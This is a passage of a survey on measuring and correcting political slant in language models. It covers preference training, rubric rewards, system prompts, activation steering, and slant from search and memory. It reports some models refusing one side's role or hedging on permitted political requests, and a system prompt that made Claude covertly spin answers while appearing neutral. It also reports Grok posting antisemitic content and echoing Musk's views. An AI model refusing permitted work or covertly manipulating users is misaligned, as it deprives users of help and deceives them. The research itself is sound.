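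The loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss is again 0.63, although the model is now less likely to give the preferred answer. A developer who watches only the loss can miss this, so they also have to read what the model writes.

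The choice of rejected answers matters just as much. The rejected answer above supports licences. If every rejected answer supports gun control, the model can lower its loss by arguing less for gun control, and may end up slanted the other way. The developer should therefore pair the same balanced answer with a second rejected answer that argues only against licences. If the preferred answers are vaguer than the rejected ones, the model will also learn to be vague.

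In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda showed that such training can be done with a few thousand examples. They took posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning political forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, filtered the posts, wrote an instruction to fit each one, and wrote one answer that agreed with the target ideology and one that opposed it. This produced about 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones. In one right-leaning pair, the question is how to find credible sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer recommends the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one recommends the New York Times and the BBC.

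The researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single graphics processor. Both models moved towards the target ideology on the Political Compass Test and in GPT-4's ratings of their answers to a handful of prompts, such as "Tell me what you think of Donald Trump and explain the reason."

The form of the text made a large difference. Training on raw posts without instructions did little to shift the model. Using the posts as answers to instructions worked better, but the model picked up their style along with their politics, and its replies were short, in lower case and thinly argued. One Mistral model trained on left-leaning posts described itself as a libertarian when asked about its ideology. Training on the synthetic pairs produced much more coherent arguments. Agiza and colleagues were trying to create slants, but their results suggest that a few thousand well-made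 pairs would probably also help a developer correct one more than a much larger set of opinion pieces would.

### Rewarding answers against a rubric

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to write ideal answers. If the judge is an ordinary reward model, it is hard to see what it rewards, and Fulay and colleagues found that such models can lean left even after training on apolitical facts. A rubric makes the reward visible because it is a written list of criteria, which a language model scores one at a time.

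In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave, into a rubric of 329 items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Each answer's reward was a weighted sum of its scores on these items, with starting weights derived from rankings by the model being trained. They then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered that on liberal argument by the same amount. For each prompt, they picked the answer with the highest reward from a fixed set of candidates and fine-tuned the model on it, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning.

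They did this with three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and 2,000 questions on 25 US political topics. As the weights moved, all three models' answers became more conservative, including on topics the researchers had kept out of training. The change had little effect on how often the models gave harmful help. A developer could therefore use the weights to adjust a model's political slant, and an outsider who saw the weights could check what slant the developer had chosen.

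The rubric scores liberal and conservative argument separately, so it can distinguish an answer that develops both sides from one that develops neither. But a weighted sum of the two scores has trouble rewarding balance. Suppose three answers on gun control score 2 and 2, 3 and 1, and 1 and 3 for liberal and conservative argument. With equal weights, all three get the same reward. With unequal weights, one of the lopsided answers gets the highest reward. To favor the balanced answer, the developer needs another item that rewards balance directly, or a reward that is highest for answers in the middle.

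A rubric can also limit how much bias a model learns from its judges. Gaebler and colleagues used preference labels with a gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric passed on much less of it because it could only reward the behaviours on its list. A rubric should likewise limit the bias from graders who prefer one party's arguments, although a grader can still be biased when scoring the individual items.

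People can supply the standard instead. For *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind built a dataset of 300 examples. Each has a question on a sensitive topic, a human-written answer, a rating of the answer's neutrality and links to sources for the various views. They report no statistical difference between the trained model's results on topics in the dataset and on separate topics. That is encouraging for such a small dataset, though a small test can miss a real difference.

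### Political Consistency Training

Political Consistency Training, from Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, is the most complete published attempt to train a model for political fairness. It targets unequal treatment more than stated opinions. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a ten-point critique of Christianity but said it couldn't help with "a blanket attack on Islam", and offered a narrower critique of particular doctrines and movements instead.

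The training topics come from Wikipedia's list of about a thousand controversial issues. The researchers used a language model to select the roughly 500 with a clear left and right side in US or Western politics. They then made 500 prompts of the form "Tell me about gun control" and another 500 asking how good or bad a particular position or figure is. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with LoRA and a kind of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt.

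Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the answers in two roles. For the prompts about how good or bad something is, a helpfulness judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. A refusal or extreme hedging receives a reward of −4, and a direct and thoughtful answer receives +2. For the "Tell me about" prompts, a sentiment judge compares each answer with left-wing and right-wing versions written for that topic and scores it from 1 (left) to 5 (right). The midpoint, 3, receives the highest reward.

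Phan and colleagues found that training with the sentiment judge alone leads to hedging, and training with the helpfulness judge alone leads to arguing whatever the prompt suggests. Mixing the two kinds of prompt, each scored by only one judge, discourages both. As a further safeguard, the sentiment judge also rates each answer's helpfulness, and the researchers multiply that judge's rewards for helpfulness and balance. The table shows the effect of multiplying, using the paper's values.

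| Answer to "Tell me about gun control" | Reward for balance | Reward for helpfulness | If added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantial | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but substantial | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but substantial | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the researchers added the rewards, a garbled answer with no slant would earn as much as an informative but strongly slanted one, and more than half the maximum. With multiplication, the garbled answer earns nothing. A hedged answer still beats a strongly slanted one, by 4 to 3, so the sentiment prompts alone do not rule out hedging, and the model also needs the helpfulness prompts.

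The results are striking given that the model has only 14 billion parameters and was trained on only 1,000 prompts. In the table below, GPT-5.5 gave the first two scores, and the last column shows results on Anthropic's test of paired requests, which is worded differently from the training prompts.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
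| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | not given |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

On Anthropic's test, refusals fell from 4 per cent to none, so the gain does not come from refusing both sides. The model volunteered opposing arguments only slightly more often. It still had the highest Sentiment Consistency when Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek was the judge, though DeepSeek gave it only 45.2 per cent.

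The comparison with the commercial models favours the trained one, however, because the test resembles its training. The test's judge and the sentiment judge used in training rely on the same list of 38 manipulation techniques. Half the training prompts use one of the test's five phrasings, "Tell me how good X is", and the topics probably overlap too, since any list of controversial issues is likely to include abortion and gun control. Sentiment Consistency still rose by 32 to 40 points on the three phrasings least like the training prompts, so the model learned more than how to answer particular phrasings. But Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than the trained model on two of those three. The rise from 82 to 98 per cent on Anthropic's test is more convincing.

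A Sentiment Consistency of 61.5 per cent also leaves a lot of slant. If a slight bias counts as half a mark, the judge found some bias in at least 38 per cent of the pairs, and possibly in as many as 77 per cent.

Some effects reached well beyond the training prompts. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, then calculated how many people from one group it valued as much as one person from another. Training reduced the typical gap between moderates and other political groups, such as conservatives or socialists, from a factor of about 28 to about 5. The gap between racial groups also shrank, although the method doesn't reward valuing lives equally. The model probably learned something general about treating groups alike, but the researchers tested only one model.

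### Whose midpoint

A model trained towards the midpoint between two anchors takes on any slant in the anchors. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), if the left anchor is at −0.8 and a mild right anchor is at +0.2, the "balanced" answer is at −0.3. The trained model would then score well with any judge that defined balance the same way.

This is a practical risk, because some models resist writing one of the anchors. Phan and colleagues tried four models as anchor writers. Claude Opus 4.7 produced usable pairs for every topic, Grok 4.3 for 99.4 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 97.6 per cent, but GPT-5.5 for only 44.6 per cent. In most of GPT-5.5's pairs, the left and right versions were nearly the same. In 1.9 per cent, GPT-5.5 refused the right-wing role or gave a left-leaning answer in it, mainly on topics related to identity and race.

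The audit checks that each anchor leans the intended way and that the two differ clearly. It doesn't check that they are equally far from the centre, so the Gemini anchors the researchers chose could still be lopsided. Panels of Democrats and Republicans could rate a sample of the anchors, and the developer could discard pairs that one panel rates as much more extreme than the other does. The researchers suggest trying anchors that people write and label.

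The anchors also represent only two political sides. All the training topics and test pairs come from US or Western politics, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the topics and the list of manipulation techniques will need adapting elsewhere. A Dutch developer would have to choose which of a dozen parties to use as the two ends of the scale, and might need separate scales for economics and culture. The tests are also single questions, so they would not detect a slant that appears only after a user has revealed a political opinion over several turns.

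Survey data can help adapt a model to other countries. In 2024, Cheng Li and colleagues built CultureLLM from just 50 questions in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as family, religion and work. They used a language model to reword the questions into more training examples, then fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 for each of nine cultures on that culture's typical answers. These versions did better than the original by an average of 8.1 per cent on 60 sets of culture-related tasks, such as recognising offensive language. The method concerns culture more than party politics. It also aims to match public opinion, which has drawbacks as a target because a country's average answer on abortion or the role of women hides disagreement that a politically fair model has to represent.

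### Labelling slanted answers

A developer may have only slanted training answers, perhaps because all the available writers or models lean one way. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to use such answers by labelling them. Every training prompt states the editorial perspective from which someone will judge the answer, such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". Once the model is in use, the prompt instead names a perspective that never appeared in training, "UNBIASED", and describes it as treating all political views with equal rigour. The researchers hope the model learns to associate the slant with the labels and leaves it out when the label changes.

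The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 3,240 pairs of opposing prompts from four labelled perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. An answer was strong when its label favoured the prompt's side and weak when it didn't. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these answers in three ways: with the correct labels, with no labels, and with shuffled labels that did not match the answers. The shuffled version tests whether extra text in the prompt is enough to help. They trained each version with five different random seeds and tested it on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

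| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handed pairs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The correct labels helped and the shuffled ones did not, so the model must have learned what the labels meant. But the original model did much better than any of the fine-tuned versions when given the same request for unbiased answers. Training on slanted answers without labels lowered even-handedness by 32 points, and the labels prevented only 15 points of that loss. A developer with a reasonably fair model would do better not to train on the slanted answers. Labels make sense when the slanted data teaches something else the developer needs, such as a newspaper's writing style.

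Harris and colleagues warn that the judge may favour the style of the training answers, because a model from the same family wrote them. The method also teaches the model to produce any slant given in the label, so anyone who can edit the prompt can ask for "strong conservative" as easily as for "UNBIASED".

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about their goals and tests than about the training meant to achieve those goals. Anthropic has outlined its character training and listed some of the traits it rewards. One is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as either liberal or conservative. Its constitution is also public, which made the rubric experiment possible. But outsiders can't tell from these documents how strongly the training rewards neutrality compared with, say, avoiding offence.

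OpenAI publishes its test for five types of bias and a specification of how its models should behave, which includes goals for neutrality. In 2025 it reported that GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias on the test than their predecessors, but it did not explain which change in training was responsible. Neither company has published enough detail for another developer to repeat its correction, unlike Phan and colleagues, who published their reward values and prompts.

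Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had either evaded such questions or repeated the official position. Perplexity had experts list about 300 censored subjects and trained a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. It used the classifier to select about 40,000 prompts, collected factual answers with the reasoning behind them, and trained R1 on the result. It released the new version as R1 1776 in February 2025. In Perplexity's own tests, on over 1,000 examples, the model answered the sensitive questions fully and reasoned about as well as before on other benchmarks.

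Censorship is easier to correct than a partisan slant because there are facts to restore, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. There is no comparable factual answer to how strict gun control should be. Developers must still judge which censored subjects to cover in training, and the model may keep giving its old answers on any they leave out.

### Changed answers, unchanged positions

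A model that learns to give balanced answers may keep its old policy preferences. After Political Consistency Training, Qwen3-14B's answers to paired requests were almost perfectly even-handed, but when it had to choose between US policy proposals, it still mostly picked the Democrats'. Its score on those choices moved from −8.1 to −5.0, the same as Claude Opus 4.7's, on a scale where Joe Biden scored −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. The method targets covert manipulation, so this is not a failure by its own standard, but it would matter if a company used the model to rank policy proposals.

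In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos compared fine-tuning a model with telling it which ideology to adopt. They fine-tuned three small models for each of five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, using party manifestos, bills before Congress and statements by 447 US politicians. On the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive and centrist versions were 2.44 points apart with instructions alone and 7.38 points apart with fine-tuning alone. But neighbouring positions, such as progressive left and ordinary left, remained too close to distinguish statistically.

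The title's "superficial mimicry" refers to earlier work that relied on prompts, and fine-tuning does seem to change models somewhat more deeply. The fine-tuned models kept to their ideology in a task unlike the quizzes, deciding which of 1,000 bills to co-sponsor. The evidence is mixed, though, because instructions alone moved the two extreme versions of each model further apart. On a scale from 0 to 1 derived from those decisions, the gap was 0.72 to 0.76 with instructions alone and 0.53 to 0.65 after fine-tuning. The task also named the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could have made many of its choices just by supporting its own side. Paschalides and colleagues show that training can change a model's behaviour on several tasks, but they did not examine the models' internal workings to see whether anything like a position had changed.

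Tam examined the internals of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-training consisted of repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. She used a tool that breaks the model's internal activations into thousands of features and found five that corresponded to recognisable party talking points, such as attacks on Biden. Some of these features were active on some of her 84 sentence openings in the base model, but none was active on any of them in the post-trained model.

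Tam then added two of the features to the activations while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally. This suggests that the correction is fairly robust, but in earlier work on the same post-trained model, she had pushed the activations along the whole direction that separates Republican from Democratic language, and the model reversed its stances and invented political authorities. She concludes that post-training had disconnected the partisan structure from the model's answers without removing it.

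This is one small model from 2024, and Tam identified the five features by reading the tweets that activated them most. Any useful model also has to keep some partisan structure, since it must tell Republican arguments from Democratic ones to present both fairly. Tam suspects that a conversation in which users reveal their politics could be enough to reconnect this structure, which would fit Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models change their answers when the asker claims a party. A developer should therefore test a corrected model in long conversations with openly partisan users as well as on single neutral questions.

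## Changing answers while the model is running

A developer can also change a model's political answers without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually do this by rewriting the system prompt, and more rarely by altering the model's activations while it writes. Search results and stored memories about the user also change the answers, often in ways the developer didn't intend.

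### What a system prompt can and cannot do

A language model calculates the probability of each next token from all the preceding text. When someone asks a chatbot about gun control, that text starts with the system prompt, followed by any earlier messages and search results, and then the question. Adding a line to the system prompt therefore affects every new conversation immediately, and deleting the line ends that effect just as quickly.

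The rest of the text also affects how well the line works. An instruction to present both sides may work well on a neutral question but badly after the user has written three angry paragraphs about the gun lobby. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over users' messages, which makes the model more likely to follow the prompt but doesn't guarantee it. The line also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model knows the arguments for gun control much better than those against, it may write a strong case for and a weak case against, even when asked for two strong ones.

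Anthropic adds its own prompt to conversations on claude.ai, but a company that connects its software directly to the same model, through the API, doesn't get that prompt automatically. A buyer who tests the model on the website may therefore see more even-handed answers than the company will get.

### Anthropic's even-handedness prompt

Phan and colleagues measured how Anthropic's published prompt affects Claude Opus 4.7. They changed "Claude should" to "you should" in the prompt's section on even-handedness and placed that section before each of their paired requests.

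| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The prompt made the framing of the two sides more similar, but it reduced helpfulness by almost the same amount. Many answers that the judge had rated fully helpful became only partially helpful.

The wording of the prompt probably explains much of this. In it, Anthropic asks the model to make the best case that a position's defenders would make, then to end with opposing perspectives or factual disputes. But the helpfulness judge accepts only one brief caveat and marks an answer down for discussing opposing views at length. A student who needs a one-sided speech for a debate would also want little discussion of opposing views, while someone trying to decide how to vote might find the longer answer more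 useful.

Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove covert bias. Their result supports this for one prompt and one model, but a prompt without the rule about endings could do better. Political Consistency Training raised both scores on a much smaller model, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

xAI's model Grok replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. Several times in 2025, xAI had to withdraw changes to Grok's instructions. In February, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

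On 14 May, Grok began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The person had got around the company's review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month. When The Decoder (2025) covered that episode, xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

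In June, Musk was unhappy with some of Grok's answers and proposed a much larger correction. He said xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain on the result. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reports that he also asked the public for "divisive facts", meaning claims that are politically incorrect but true. The rewriting model could put its own slant into the new corpus, as Trhlik and colleagues suspect happened with their polite rewrites of toxic sentences.

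The worst failure followed in July. Late on 7 July, an update brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then experimented with the instructions to find the cause, and its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blamed three of them:

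- Tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
- Understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them in the reply.
- Reply like a human and keep it engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. None of them contains a position on any policy, and two don't mention politics, so a reviewer checking the prompt for political bias could easily have approved them. Testing Grok with single neutral questions would probably have missed the problem too, because its replies depended on earlier posts in the thread.

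xAI removed the obsolete code and published the new prompt. But on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative reproduces the post, in which he expected the next foundation model, the one underlying the chatbot, to be much better. The company had blamed its instructions and Musk was blaming the training. Both could be right, since the instructions may have triggered the replies while the corpus supplied their content. xAI's experiments are the better evidence, but the statement gave only their conclusions.

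Grok 4 launched within days of the antisemitic posts. When asked "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and tried to match it. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the July posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI again responded by changing the prompt. Willison (2025) records a new line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also instructed the model not to search for its own identity or preferences, and later added "even when asked". The wording of a question also affected how Grok answered. The Decoder reported that when a question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok drew on a range of sources and produced tables of arguments for and against.

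### Tests of later Grok models

Later versions of Grok have not moved steadily towards balance. Grok 4 passed 96 per cent of Anthropic's paired requests in November 2025, while Grok 4.3 passed 53 per cent when Phan and colleagues ran the test. They may have used a different grader, but a stricter one is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90 per cent in their run. Grok 4.3 also refused 10 per cent of the requests, more than any other model they compared.

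When Grok 4.3 had to choose between US policy proposals, it scored +3.0, on the Republican side of Phan and colleagues' scale, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored on the Democratic side. Yet two-fifths of Grok's answers in the Washington Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments. A model can evidently favour one side when it has to choose and the other when it writes freely. These tests can't show which of xAI's changes made Grok differ from its rivals, or whether the company ever trained on a rewritten corpus.

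### Answering as a person from another country

A prompt can also give the model an identity. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared OpenAI models' answers to questions about values with national survey data. Without such a prompt, the answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4 and two later versions, this brought the answers closer to the survey results in 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

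That is a large improvement for one sentence of prompting, but the prompt failed to help in 19 to 29 per cent of countries, and the models are now old. Like CultureLLM, the method targets a country's average answer, which hides disagreement within the country. In newer work on assigned identities, Paschalides and colleagues had mixed results when they told models which US political ideology to adopt.

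The instruction may work differently depending on the language of the conversation. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Political Compass Test in more than 30 languages and found that the models' stances on the same statements varied with the language. A developer who wants answers typical of Pakistan should therefore check them in Urdu and Punjabi as well as English.

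### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes the model's calculations instead of its instructions. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *h*. If a direction *v* in that space separates left-wing from right-wing statements, a developer can push the model along it:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength and sign of the push. Setting it to zero restores the original model.

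To find the direction, Nadeem and colleagues turned statements from the Political Compass Test into pairs with opposing meanings, in English, Urdu and Punjabi. They ran the pairs through the model and trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell the two sides apart. Each classifier's weights give the direction for its layer. A stronger version combines several layers, relying most on those where the two sides are easiest to distinguish.

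A direction that works in English may point somewhere else in Urdu. The researchers therefore introduced Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, which first rotates each language's activations to line up with the English ones. It then averages the difference between neutral and biased activations across languages and uses this as a single direction for all of them. (The printed equations subtract this difference, which would push the model away from neutral, so one of the signs is presumably a misprint.)

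The method also varies the strength of the push at each token:

*γ* = *γ*ₘₐₓ(1 − *u*)

The uncertainty *u* is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability and 1 when all tokens are equally likely. With only two possible tokens, an even split would give no push, while a 90–10 split would give *u* = 0.47 and a push of 53 per cent of the maximum. The aim is to correct confident, slanted answers and leave low-confidence ones alone. But a model may be as confident in an election result as in a partisan claim, and this formula would push equally hard on both. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that the link between confidence and ideology may not hold for ambiguous questions.

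Steering was tested on two open models with 7 billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. It moved their stances closer to neutral, and in most languages the average stance was no longer statistically distinguishable from neutral. Aligning the languages first gave more even results than steering each one separately, particularly in Asian languages with little training text. DeepSeek's model responded more strongly than Mistral's.

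These results are promising but weaker than they seem. Before any steering, the averages for German, French, Spanish, Hindi and Bengali were already indistinguishable from neutral. The researchers derived the directions from Political Compass statements and measured success on the same test, so steering may have changed how the models answer the test more than how they write about politics. Their quality measure covers length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so it would not detect false statements. The researchers also warn that, because English is the reference for every other language, any slant in the English activations could spread to the others.

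Steering also requires access to the model's internal calculations. The developer of a commercial chatbot has that access, but its customers generally don't.

### Why a correction in the weights can fail in use

Training changes how a model responds to a given text, but the answer still depends on that text. Suppose training raises the chance of a balanced answer to a neutral question about gun control from 50 to 98 per cent, or from even odds to 49 to 1. If a heavily partisan conversation divides the odds by 20, the chance of a balanced answer falls to 71 per cent. Without the training it would have been about 5 per cent, so the training still helps a great deal. But a developer who tested only neutral questions would think the model almost never failed.

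People can also undo a correction deliberately. To get their slanted anchors, Phan and colleagues used system prompts that described the model as a secret left-wing or right-wing activist. They instructed it to seem neutral and avoid false claims while spinning every answer towards its side. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on every topic, although it is ordinarily one of the more even-handed models. A company that builds a chatbot on such a model could give the chatbot a hidden slant in the same way, and users would see the answers but not the system prompt.

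Anyone who can run the model on their own computer can steer it, as Tam did when she reversed a Llama model's stances. Developers can prevent this only by keeping the weights private, and even then search and memory can unintentionally slant the model's answers.

### Slanted search results

A chatbot with web search adds the pages it finds to the model's input. If those pages favour one candidate, even a politically balanced model may write a slanted summary of them.

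In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots. It looked for citations of partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, such as The Alaska Independent, which belongs to the left-leaning American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator, run by the Republican-aligned group One Nation. Of 168 answers to election questions, 48.2 per cent cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the rates for each chatbot:

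| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Judging by the percentages, each chatbot gave 24 answers, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is only two answers. NewsGuard's questions involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, which probably made citations more likely than in ordinary use. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels such sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Even so, the chatbots almost never gave warnings, which is hard to excuse.

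Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. A search tool that gives every page equal weight will draw more on whichever side publishes more, even if the model has no political slant.

A month later, NPR found a similar problem with a network of sites promoting mostly Democratic candidates. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, about half of those NPR collected. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out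 who ran the sites.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting that network. This suggests that a developer can keep such sites out of answers through the search system, without retraining the model. But Google's Gemini still cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers in NewsGuard's audit, so whatever kept that network out doesn't block every partisan site.

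These audits count citations but don't measure how far the sources changed the answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a controlled experiment. It asked four models from 2024 who owned each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and varied the pages the models could consult. Articles from a country's state media, a type of text that also appears in training data, shifted the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, written for foreign readers.

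Pooling state media from every country involved in a dispute made the answers more consistent across languages and less biased towards whoever controlled the territory. But those answers agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. State media reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source and raised it in only 2. A search tool that supplies equal amounts of each side's propaganda may therefore make a chatbot more balanced but less accurate, so sources should also be chosen for quality.

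### Memory of the user

Many chatbots also store details from earlier conversations and add them to later ones. The Princeton group that audited 160 people's ChatGPT accounts before the 2026 midterms designed its audit to measure the effect of this memory. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension submitted the same questions to each account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote.

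ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be due to chance. The researchers asked each question twice in each setting so they could measure this variation and subtract it. Two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated every answer on a scale from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), and were not told whether memory was on.

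The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The evidence that memory shifted answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, is somewhat weaker (*p* < 0.05). The researchers had not told ChatGPT anyone's party, so any cues must have come from what was already in the account.

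A tenth of a point is too small for most users to notice, and the results are preliminary. But an average can hide larger shifts for people who discuss politics often. The comparison may also understate the effect of personalisation, because a chatbot often has access to a user's name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off. Shifts in opposite directions would largely cancel out in the average, so ChatGPT could look unbiased across all users while giving each party's supporters slightly friendlier answers. To detect this, a developer has to compare answers for the same user with memory on and off, and report the results separately for each party.

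## Whether a correction survives later training and other languages

A developer usually keeps training a model after correcting it, for example to write better code, and other companies may fine-tune it for their own products. Any of this training could undo the correction. Hardly anyone has tested whether corrections to political slant survive it, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other values, such as whether an AI accepts human control or cares about animals.

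### Why a model might drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They start from the fact that predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, since a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. A model has limited capacity, so learning several datasets is like compressing them into a fixed space, with the largest taking up most of it.

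Ji and colleagues' theorem covers three datasets: a huge one for pretraining, a much smaller one for post-training, and an even smaller one added later. As the added dataset grows, the model's fit to both of the others gets worse. How much faster the fit to the post-training data worsens depends on the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

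On this view, if the corpus leans left, even a little later training could bring the lean back after a political correction made with only a few thousand balanced answers.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. One is that each dataset contains a few very common answers and many rare ones, distributed in a particular mathematical pattern. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also treats the model as if it learned all three datasets together, but in practice it learns them one after another, and the latest data often has more influence than its size would suggest.

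Their experiments test two predictions, one of which is that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at three points. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Part of the difference might also be because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

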